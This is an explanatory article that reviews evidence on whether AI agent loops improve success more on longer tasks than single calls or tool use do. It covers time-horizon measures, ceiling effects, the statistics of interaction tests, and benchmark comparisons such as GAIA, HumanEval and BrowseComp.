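# Do AI agent loops help more on longer tasks? The evidence

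## The claim, the three configurations and how task length is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The software around it carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to pick its next action. The loop ends when the model submits its work or runs out of its budget of steps, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The same model can also work without a loop, answering one prompt with one piece of text. Loops cost more and take longer. A common view is that they help a great deal on tasks that take a person hours but hardly at all on tasks that take minutes.

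Loop gain is a model's success rate in an agent loop minus its success rate on the same tasks without one. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks with the loop and 45% without it has a loop gain of 15 percentage points. The strong form of the claim is that loop gain is near zero on tasks of a few minutes and rises steadily with task length. The weak form is only that loop gain is larger on average for tasks longer than about an hour than for shorter ones, so it allows large gains on some short tasks and none on some long ones.

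Which form holds matters to anyone deciding how much autonomy to allow. If the strong form holds, a company that forbids unsupervised operation loses little on short tasks but a lot on long ones, and tests made of short questions badly understate what a model can do in a loop. If only the weak form holds, a task's length is at best a rough guide to whether it needs an agent.

### One bug in four set-ups

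Researchers compare three main configurations. In a single call, the model gives one answer to one prompt, without tools or feedback from an environment, though it may reason at length first. A tool-augmented model can use search, code execution or similar tools, but within a short or fixed exchange that it does not direct. An autonomous configuration runs the model in an agent loop, without human input, until it submits a result. A fixed pipeline, in which the programmer sets the order of model calls in advance, is an intermediate arrangement. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, makes the same distinction between "workflows", which follow predefined code paths, and "agents", in which the model directs its own process.

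A small bug illustrates the differences. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) prints part of a run in which a model tries to repair a 3,093-line file that sorts equations into types. The code misclassifies some equations because it never checks that all their powers are the same, and the model's repair adds a condition to one line. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 software issues of this sort from 12 Python projects. On average, an issue report has 195 words, a project has 438,000 lines of code, and a fix touches about 33 lines.

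For a single call, somebody has to choose in advance which code goes in the prompt. Jimenez and colleagues used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to pick files. In almost half of the cases, the files it picked within a 27,000-token limit included none of those changed by the real fix. The model writes a patch using the report, the retrieved files and its general knowledge, then stops. If the equation-sorting file is missing from the prompt, the model has to guess what the code looks like. Even if the file is included, the model gets no feedback on whether the patch runs.

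A tool-augmented exchange might let the model search the project once and run code once before it answers. The model can now find the faulty function and read the right lines before it writes anything. It can also try the patch once. If the test fails, it can change its answer, but it can't test the new version.

The best-known fixed pipeline for repairing bugs is *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024). The model first receives the issue report and a tree of file names, and lists the files most likely to need changes; a separate similarity search adds others. Next it receives only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and narrows the list, then reads the remaining code in full and marks the places to edit. From those snippets, it writes several candidate patches. It also writes tests meant to reproduce the bug. An ordinary program runs the tests, uses the results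 to rank the patches and submits the top one. The model never uses the results to write a better patch, and no later stage revisits the choice of files. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, adopts a simplified version of this pipeline for software repair.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes the simplest agent loop. The model writes a thought and then an action, the environment returns an observation, and all three are added to the text the model reads before the next step. At step t, the model chooses an action a_t given the context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), which records every observation and action so far. A thought counts as an action that changes only the context.

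Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent on this pattern. On the equation bug, the model can search the project, open the file 100 lines at a time, replace lines 404 to 407 and get the altered lines back. If an edit breaks the syntax, a checker rejects it and returns the error. The model can also run tests, read the failure message and go back to any earlier stage, including choosing the file.

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that supplies an agent's prompts, tools, memory and loop. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines of code, which call the model repeatedly, give it one tool (the command line) and limit cost and steps.

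### Why the loop might help more on long tasks, and why it might not

One reason to expect agent loops to help more on longer tasks is that the prompt can often contain everything needed for a task of a few minutes, while a task of several hours usually depends on facts that nobody knew when the prompt was written. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes the next problem. This definition comes close to limiting long tasks to those that need a loop, so some of the pattern may come from how researchers choose the tasks.

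Testing and repair are another reason to expect loops to help more on longer tasks. Longer tasks leave more room for errors, and a single call cannot detect them. Finally, some tasks are too big for one answer, which can easily hold a 33-line patch but may not fit a project with many dependent parts.

The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect measure of how much an agent loop could help. METR observes that agents are often faster than people because they write code in one go where a person would iterate, and because they need to look fewer things up. Some of the time in a long task therefore goes to searching and retrying that a model with the relevant knowledge can skip, with or without a loop. Anthropic recommends agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. Length doesn't determine this, since a routine data conversion can be long but predictable, and a five-minute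 search for a fault can be unpredictable.

The loop could also do worse as tasks get longer, because errors can accumulate. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and no error is ever repaired, the chance that every step succeeds is about 90% for ten steps and 37% for a hundred. Agents can beat these odds if they recover from their errors, but they often miss the chance in runs that fail. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the original error entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the loop delivered evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures cannot show how often agents catch their mistakes and go on to succeed.

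Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found signs that this weakness is shrinking. They sorted failed runs by cause for two OpenAI models. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 version from November 2023, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early or submitting unchecked work, though o1's failures were on harder tasks. Early stopping is a bigger problem on day-long tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), which sets 12-hour tasks, reports a trial of scaffolds that restart an idle agent or hold it to a stated goal. These often raised scores, though not for every task and model.

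A long run also fills the context with old output. SWE-agent solved 15% of 300 bugs when Yang and colleagues let it keep its full history, and 18% when the software shortened every observation except the last five to one line. The difference is nine bugs, so the result is only suggestive.

On short tasks, an agent loop can lower scores. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a test in which a model fills in one missing method in a file. A loop of ten steps did worse than no loop, mainly, it seems, because the agent ran out of steps. With 75 steps, the loop did as well as no loop. Yao and colleagues had mixed results with ReAct on short factual questions. It scored 27.4% on one set, against 29.4% for reasoning without actions, and 60.9% on another, against 56.3%. The strong form of the claim therefore needs "near zero" to include negative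 gains.

Most of these mechanisms, both helpful and harmful, have larger effects on longer tasks. Reasoning about the mechanisms alone will not show whether the helpful or the harmful effects grow faster.

### Human time

Task length here means how long a skilled person takes to complete the task. Counting the agent's steps would be a poor substitute because failures add steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty.

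METR times paid professionals as they attempt its tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and for most of the longer tasks they earn bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. They know the field but not the particular project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who maintains the code might need far less time.

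Kwa and colleagues measure each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary mean is two and a half. Human times are roughly log-normal, with a long tail of slow attempts, and the geometric mean predicts model success better than the ordinary mean does. They exclude failed attempts because many had causes that don't apply to models. Some contractors lacked the expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded others for giving up quickly and moving on to a task they could finish. Excluding failures probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for them raises the models' measured horizons by 28–47%.

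METR uses estimates when it has no reliable timing. In the 2025 study, the lengths of 148 tasks were based on human attempts and those of 21 on researchers' estimates, which drew on trial runs and the times for similar tasks. Seven research-engineering tasks count as eight hours because the people attempting them had eight hours to score as high as they could. Other collections have no timings. For SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, annotators guessed how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code.

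### The 50% time horizon

With a human time for each task, METR can summarise an AI system in one number. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which a fitted curve gives the system an even chance of success. Kwa and colleagues fit this curve for each system:

p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The log-odds (the logarithm of the success probability divided by the failure probability) are linear in log t, so each doubling of task length lowers them by the same amount.

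GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Taking a factor of five for illustration gives β ≈ 0.86 (with natural logarithms), so GPT-5 would succeed on about 80% of 27-minute tasks and about 25% of eight-hour tasks. These are averages over uneven results. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and sometimes succeeded on the rest. Newer models have much longer horizons. METR now marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

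A time horizon measures a model together with its scaffold. In the 2025 study, METR ran its longer tasks in agent loops and its shortest, those under a minute, with a simple prompt. The success rate falls as tasks get longer, which shows that long tasks are harder for AI systems. It doesn't show how much the loop helps, because measuring that would require testing the same model on the same tasks without the loop.

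### Loop against no loop, and loop against loop

Much of the published work on scaffolds compares one loop with another. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own and finds no significant difference in time horizon. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and file reading, and a single model's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points between them. Neither study directly measures loop gain, because every scaffold in both lets the model act, read the result and act again.

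In one experiment, Yang and colleagues measured the gain from using a loop separately from the gain from using a better one. On 300 bugs, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% in a single call with retrieved files, 11% in a plain loop with a command line, and 18% in the SWE-agent loop. The plain loop added about 8 percentage points, and the better loop added another 7.

Even the 8 points reflect more than the loop itself. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark of code optimisation, notes that its single-shot and agentic settings differ in how the model gets its context and what form its answer must take. The same is true of most such comparisons. Claude 3 Opus's results on the full SWE-bench show how much this matters. In a single call, with files picked by keyword search, it solved 3.8% of issues. Yang and colleagues measured 10.5% in the SWE-agent loop. But a single call solved 9.4% when Jimenez and colleagues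 gave the model the files that the real fix had changed, cut down to the edited lines and their surroundings. Although no engineer would have that information in advance, the result means that for this model, most of what the loop added on these bugs could have come from finding the right code, and little from testing and repair.

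## How to tell a gain that grows with task length from a ceiling effect

An agent loop cannot raise a model's success rate by more than the share of tasks the model fails without it. If a model already solves 95% of five-minute tasks in a single call, a loop can add at most 5 percentage points. Because of this ceiling effect, a small gain on short tasks and a larger one on longer tasks may reflect only how much room there was for improvement. The gain is also near zero on tasks the model almost always fails with or without a loop, which is called a floor effect.

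### Three answers from the same data

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 10 minutes without a loop and 60 minutes with one, and each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 in both configurations. That slope is realistic, since the gap that Kwa and colleagues found between 80% and 50% horizons corresponds to a drop of 0.54 to 0.69 per doubling. The horizon formula then gives these success rates:

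| Human time | Success without loop | Success with loop | Gain in points | Success ratio | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 88.0% | 97.2% | 9 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| 4 minutes | 68.9% | 91.2% | 22 | 1.3 | 1.55 |
| 24.5 minutes | 31.5% | 68.5% | 37 | 2.2 | 1.55 |
| 4 hours | 6.0% | 23.1% | 17 | 3.9 | 1.55 |
| 16 hours | 1.9% | 8.3% | 6 | 4.4 | 1.55 |

In percentage points, the gain rises and then falls as tasks get longer. The ratio of success rates keeps rising, so by that measure the loop helps most on the longest tasks. The log-odds gain is 0.6 × log₂(60/10) ≈ 1.55 at every length, so by that measure length makes no difference. The share of failures the loop removes falls from 77% on one-minute tasks to only 7% on 16-hour tasks, so by that measure it helps most on the shortest tasks.

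In this model, loop gain grows with task length up to half an hour and then shrinks, so a study could find either trend depending on the task lengths it covered. Neither trend would show that the loop works differently on long tasks.

The results in *Three Roles, One Model* (2026) look like a floor effect. It compares two scaffolds for a small model, rather than a loop with no loop, and sorts tasks by difficulty level instead of human time. The fuller scaffold raised success from 5.3% to 14.0% at the easiest level and from 2.1% to 4.2% at the middle one, but success fell from 1.6% to zero at the hardest. The shrinking gain is little evidence of whether the scaffold suits hard tasks, because the model solved so few of them with either scaffold.

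### Where the gain peaks

Write h₀ for the horizon without the loop and h₁ for the horizon with it. With equal slopes, the gain on tasks of length t is

gain(t) = σ(β(log h₁ − log t)) − σ(β(log h₀ − log t))

The gain peaks where the two curves are equally steep. The steepness of σ at z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is the same at z and −z and falls as z moves away from zero. Two different points are therefore equally steep only if they lie at equal distances on either side of zero. So at the peak, log h₁ − log t = log t − log h₀, and the success rate with the loop equals the failure rate without it. Solving for t gives t = √(h₀h₁), the geometric mean of the two horizons, which in the example is √(10 × 60) ≈ 24.5 minutes.

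As models improve, the gain from the loop peaks on longer tasks. Suppose a better model has a horizon of 2 hours without the loop and 12 hours with it. The loop still multiplies the horizon by six, but the gain now peaks on tasks that take 4.9 hours. The gain drops from 22 points to 4 on four-minute tasks and rises from 17 to 37 on four-hour tasks.

This is enough to change whether the weak form of the claim is true, that is, whether loop gain is larger on average above an hour than below it. If tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 16 hours, the older model's average gain is about 27 points on tasks under an hour and 18 on longer ones, so the weak form is false. For the newer model, the averages are 9 and 33, so it is true. A comparison of gains on shorter and longer tasks is therefore hard to interpret without the success rates of the model that produced it.

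### Choosing a scale

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades. In statistics, an interaction is an effect whose size depends on another variable, as loop gain might depend on task length. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) revive a 1978 argument by the psychologist Geoff Loftus that many interactions disappear when the researcher changes the scale of measurement. In their example of a 100 km drive, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, so the two changes are equal when measured in speed but not in time. Memory experiments have a floor like the one in the table. After a long enough delay people forget nearly everything, so differences between groups have to shrink whether or not the groups forget at different rates.

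*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on network statistics, calls an interaction "mechanical" if it comes only from the bend in the logistic curve and "conceptual" if it is present in the underlying model. The rise and fall in percentage points in the example is purely mechanical.

Percentage points still suit some decisions. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a mentoring scheme that cuts the share of staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The scheme works better for remote workers in log-odds and in relative terms, but it prevents far more resignations on site. They argue that the choice of scale should depend on the decision, and that researchers should report several scales where more than one is defensible. A company choosing where to pay for agents cares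 about extra tasks completed, so it should use percentage points. Testing whether the loop does something more for long tasks requires a scale on which a uniform benefit looks the same at every task length.

A uniform improvement gives the same log-odds gain at every task length only if success follows a logistic curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted a simpler curve to METR's data. It assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. This gives p(success) = 2^(−t/h), where t is the time a person would need and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Under this model, a loop that raises the horizon from 10 to 60 minutes has a log-odds gain of 1.8 on one-minute tasks, 4.1 on one-hour tasks and 13.9 on four-hour tasks. The gain in percentage points still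 rises and then falls, with a peak of 58 points at about 31 minutes.

Data on success and human time alone may not settle which description is right. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that Ord has since concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on, and shows that the curves cannot support this either. When β is at most 1, tasks that each have a constant failure rate can produce a logistic curve if the rate differs from task to task. In that case, a loop that cut every task's failure rate to a sixth of its original value would produce exactly the two curves in the worked example. The averaged log-odds gain would be constant, but the gain among tasks with the same failure rate would grow with length.

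A modest rise in the log-odds gain is therefore weak evidence that loops are especially suited to long tasks. A reversal, in which the loop lowers success on short tasks and raises it on long ones, would be much stronger evidence because no rescaling that keeps success rates in order can remove it, as Wagenmakers and colleagues explain. This is why it matters that some loops lowered scores on short tasks, though the same loop and model would also have to gain on long tasks to show a reversal.

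### The interaction test

The proper test asks whether the effect of the configuration changes with log human time. For one model tried on the same tasks with and without a loop, a suitable equation is

log-odds(success) = a + b·L + c·x + d·L·x + u

Here L is 1 with the loop and 0 without it, x is the base-2 logarithm of human time in minutes, and u adjusts for how hard each task is compared with others of its length. The log-odds gain at length x is b + d·x. In the worked example, b is 1.55, c is −0.6 and d is zero. A positive d means the gain grows with each doubling of human time. The strong form also requires b + d·x to be close to zero for tasks that take a person a few minutes.

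Testing each task length separately is a poor substitute for testing whether the gain changes with length. Starace preregistered a prediction that a multi-agent scaffold would beat a simple loop on the middle level of a benchmark but not on the easiest, which implies an interaction between scaffold and level. A significant gain at one level and a non-significant gain at the other would not establish that interaction, because the two gains could still be nearly equal.

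The task adjustment u matters because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for AI systems. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends models of this general type, called generalised linear mixed models, for AI benchmarks. They give more precise estimates than plain averages but require more assumptions. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, built a version for METR's data that could serve as a template. It adjusts for tasks and for families of similar tasks, and it replaces the straight line in log human time with a flexible curve because difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. It also accounts for the fact that repeated runs by one AI system on one task tend to have the same outcome. In 83% of these sets of runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.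 An interaction test should also let the benefit of the loop vary from task to task, or a few unusual long tasks could look like a trend.

A d of zero is a reasonable starting assumption. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares ways of fitting success curves and finds that one slope shared by all AI models predicts results on unseen task families better than a separate slope for each. This may only be because there is too little data to estimate each slope well, and the paper compares different AI models rather than one model with and without a loop.

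Occasional failures on easy tasks can also make a gain falsely appear to grow with task length. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the fitted 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, because the few failures on short tasks had been flattening the whole curve. If the loop's software in the worked example crashes in one run in twenty, regardless of the task, the log-odds gain appears to triple, from 0.5 on one-minute tasks to 1.5 on 16-hour tasks. Researchers should report such failures separately or include a ceiling below 100% in the fitted curve.

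### How many tasks the test needs

Even a well-designed test needs many tasks. Suppose a study runs 50 short tasks and 50 long ones, each once with the loop and once without, and the outcome differs between the two runs on 30% of tasks. Each task scores +1 if only the run with the loop succeeds, −1 if only the run without it succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The loop gain for each group is its average score. The scores have a standard deviation of about √0.30 ≈ 0.55, so each gain has a standard error of 0.55/√50, or 7.7 points. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is √2 times larger, about 11 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must exceed 1.96 times that, or about 21 points.

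With 50 tasks per band, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in gain between two bands if the true difference is about 31 points. Detecting a true difference of 10 points that reliably would take roughly 470 tasks per band. In the worked example, the gains at 4 and 24.5 minutes differ by 15 points, which a study with 50 tasks per band would usually miss.

The 30% is an assumption, but chance alone can produce much of it. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, ran one agent three times on 107 tasks without changing anything. The runs disagreed on 33 tasks, so two runs differed on about 21% of tasks on average. The agreement that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data suggests a lower figure for some test suites. If the figure were 15%, the threshold would fall from 21 points to about 15.

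Fifty tasks per band is a lot by current standards. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR's data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours in 2025. With 14 tasks per band and 30% of them changing outcome, the threshold is about 41 points, which is more than any gain in the worked example. A regression on all task lengths uses the data better than comparing two bands, but it can't make up for having so few long tasks. *AgenticSTS* (2026), which tests agents on a long strategy game, shows how inconclusive small samples are. Changing the prompts and adding a skill library together raised wins from 3 in 10 games to 6 in 10, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 37% of the time.

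Repeated runs reduce noise, but only up to a point. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. In a calculation in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. But reruns do not add new tasks. In an experiment with 13 repeats of 36 tasks, reported in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), the smallest detectable effect for one model was still 34.9 points. When money is limited, adding long tasks usually helps more than rerunning the same ones.

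### What a sound comparison holds fixed

A significant interaction is only as good as the comparison behind it. Apart from the loop, the two configurations should have the same:

- Model, including its version and reasoning settings. Barbaste and colleagues treat a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks as the minimum for comparing scaffolds.
- Tasks and scoring. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), every scaffold does the same six operations on the same code, and the researchers inspect the result instead of trusting the agent's report. An agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded writes the same message as one that has. With a single task, though, the experiment cannot reveal any effect of length.
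- Tools and starting information. Comparing a single call directly with an agent changes the tools and the loop together. A tool-augmented configuration with the agent's tools helps to separate them.
- Token budget. Loops usually use more text, and some of their gain may come from that alone. The configuration without a loop should be able to spend as much on longer reasoning or on several draft answers. A tight limit can also stop the loop on long tasks only and hide a gain that grows, so it is worth testing more than one budget.
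- Number of attempts. On the hard tasks in *ORAgentBench*, the agent passed about 14% in an average run, but 32% if one success in three runs was enough. On the easy tasks, the same change raised the rate from about 40% to 56%. The extra attempts added similar numbers of points at both levels, but they more than doubled success on hard tasks and raised it by less than half on easy ones. A study that gave only the loop extra attempts, and reported success ratios, could mistake this for a loop that helps more on harder work.

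## One call, tools and an agent loop on the same questions

Several studies have run one model on the same questions in two or three configurations. Most add tools and a loop together, so it is hard to tell how much of any gain comes from access to new facts and how much comes from acting on feedback. For example, if the number of patients in a clinical trial wasn't in a model's training data, the model can't report it, even if the task would take a person little time. A single lookup may be enough to fix that.

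### Short coding problems with everything in the prompt

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems. In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues used a version with example tests for every problem, and they included those tests in the single call's prompt too. An agent started with the same information as a single call, and its only advantage was that it could run the code and try again. The experiment therefore comes unusually close to testing the loop alone.

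The researchers re-ran three published agent designs, all of which run the model's code on example tests and respond when it fails. In LDB, a model debugs the failed code. In Reflexion, the model writes down what went wrong before trying again. LATS searches through alternative versions of the program. For comparison, the researchers built much simpler methods. "Retry" sends the same prompt up to five times and stops as soon as the code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's answers more varied. In both, an ordinary program checks the test results, and the model gets no information about why its code failed.

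| Method, using GPT-4 | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB beat the single call by 3.7 percentage points, and warming beat it by 3.6 points at less than half of LDB's cost. Reflexion and LATS scored slightly below the single call, and LATS cost about 70 times as much as the single call. The benefit on these problems seems to come from extra attempts and a test that shows when to stop. Kapoor and colleagues found no sign that the model also gained from reading about its failures.

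GPT-4 had little room to improve, since it failed only about 10% of the problems in a single call. GPT-3.5 solved 73.9% in a single call and gained 6.3 points from LDB. Its gain was larger than GPT-4's in percentage points but smaller in log-odds (0.36 against 0.48). GPT-3.5 had no retry baseline, so some or all of its gain may also come from extra attempts.

HumanEval doesn't report how long its problems take people. The results fit the strong form of the claim, which predicts that loops add almost nothing on short tasks, but they would look much the same if scores were already too close to the maximum to rise much. Kapoor and colleagues note that debugging and reflection could still help on harder programming tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

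### GAIA in 2023

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of all three configurations, and it includes measured human times. Its 466 questions have short factual answers, and many require web pages, spreadsheets or images. For one question, an annotator took eight minutes to find the enrolment of a particular trial on acne patients, as listed on a US government website.

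The questions fall into three levels according to how many steps and tools the annotators needed. Level 1 questions generally take at most five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 has no limit on either. The researchers tested GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 in ChatGPT with plugins (add-on tools such as a web browser), and GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that picked its own tools.

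| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 146 | 245 | 75 |
| Average human time | 6.8 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| Human success | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

AutoGPT scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-4 alone at Level 1, 2.2 points lower at Level 2 and the same at Level 3. Taken at face value, the loop helped less on longer questions, the opposite of the usual claim, but the evidence is very weak. At Level 2, GPT-4 alone solved about six of the 245 questions and AutoGPT solved one, a difference that could easily be chance.

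The Level 3 results are a pure floor effect. A system that solves none of 75 questions could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, so the loop might have helped slightly, hurt slightly or made no difference. Even a clear trend would have covered only short tasks, because the average human time stayed below 18 minutes.

Access to tools made a larger difference. Plugins raised GPT-4's score by 21 points at Level 1 and 7 at Level 2, putting it ahead of AutoGPT at both. One question was which city received a set of Vietnamese insect specimens. GPT-4 alone gave no answer because it could not browse the web. With browsing, it found the city in a single search, so the question required web access but not a long loop.

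The plugin scores are still a poor measure of tools without a loop. A person picked the plugins for each question, so Mialon and colleagues call the result an "oracle" estimate. GPT-4 could also use its plugins more than once. When asked for the colours of a parachute in a James Bond film, it searched, read a page and searched again with a better query, which is a short agent loop. AutoGPT's weak results may be due more to AutoGPT itself than to loops in general, since Mialon and colleagues suspect that its prompts and settings held GPT-4 back.

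Two years later, scores were no longer near the bottom of the scale. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 64.8% for the best agent on 165 GAIA questions. But like Starace's scaffold experiment on GAIA, it tests only agents, so it doesn't compare them with a single call.

### BrowseComp and questions that take people hours

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, has 1,266 questions that require long web searches. A typical question gives several obscure clues about something, such as a school, and asks for its name. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of whether search agents really search, includes a test of people on BrowseComp questions. They could use only web search, had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, and solved 30%. Their times are real measurements, but for the other 70% they are only a lower bound on how long a person would need. METR's method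 averages only successful attempts, so it would leave out the failed ones.

The study tested recent models on the questions without tools and in an agent loop that let them search, open pages and run code for up to 250 steps. It counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. With the loop, MiniMax M2.5 rose from 44.5% to 73.0%, a gain of 28.5 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. These gains are far larger than AutoGPT's on GAIA, and the questions take people far longer than GAIA's. This is consistent with the weak form of the claim, although the models and the quality of the agents had also changed.

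Some of the gain may not come from searching. In the runs without tools, the researchers switched off DeepSeek's reasoning and limited its answer to 16,384 tokens, while the agent could use a context of 256,000 tokens. They also told every model not to overthink and to commit to a best guess. A model that could reason at length would probably have scored higher without tools, so it would have gained less from the loop.

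*LiveBrowseComp* also reports results on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the test with a fixed library of documents, after the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer. The models could still search, but their average score was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory. MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0% with search and 44.5% from memory.

So when there was nothing useful to find, the models did much worse with a search loop than without one. Part of the drop probably came from the remaining documents, some of which looked relevant but didn't lead to the answer. The models also relied heavily on their own guesses. More than half of their searches started from an idea that first appeared in the model's reasoning, and when a search returned supporting evidence, the four models analysed used it less than a third of the time. On many BrowseComp questions, the loop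 may mainly help a model check an answer it already suspects.

To remove that shortcut, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. They dropped any question that one of three testers could solve within 30 minutes. People found the new set about as hard as BrowseComp, with a 31% success rate and a similar spread of times. Every model scored below 2% without tools. With the search loop, average scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4.

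The two sets take people about equally long, yet models without tools solved at least 20% of one and almost none of the other. The sets differ in whether the answers depend on facts the models could have learned in training. A curve that predicts success from human time alone would not capture this difference. If the long tasks in a collection included more recent or obscure facts than the short ones, the gain from an agent would appear to grow with length even if length had no effect.

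### One search or many

Neither BrowseComp comparison includes a configuration with search but no loop. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) includes one for a materials science task. The model has to find a material's magnetic order, which is the arrangement of its magnetic moments. Sun and Peng estimate that checking one material by hand could take hours to days, but they did not time anyone.

They tested 18 materials in three ways. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, it received the abstracts from one database search, typically 67 of them, and answered once. In the third, an agent searched four databases, read full papers and compared their findings for up to 16 rounds. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines correctness, detail, whether the top answer is up to date, and whether the citations are valid.

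| Claude model | Memory | One search | Agent loop | Loop minus one search | Loop minus memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.548 | 0.676 | 0.839 | 0.163 | 0.291 |
| Opus 5 | 0.679 | 0.701 | 0.853 | 0.152 | 0.174 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.773 | 0.732 | 0.828 | 0.096 | 0.055 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.805 | 0.710 | 0.831 | 0.121 | 0.026 |

For Sonnet 5, one search closed a little under half the gap between answering from memory and using the full agent. The loop beat one search for all four models, by more than the uncertainty from having only 18 materials. The loop's lead over memory was clear for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, but for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 it was small and could be noise.

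This is mostly because of what the models already know. A full answer includes the propagation vector, which describes how the magnetic pattern repeats through the crystal. Abstracts rarely give it, and Sonnet 5 left it out of 85% of its answers after one search. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 could often recall it. On average, these two models scored lower with the abstracts than without them, though this drop is also within the uncertainty.

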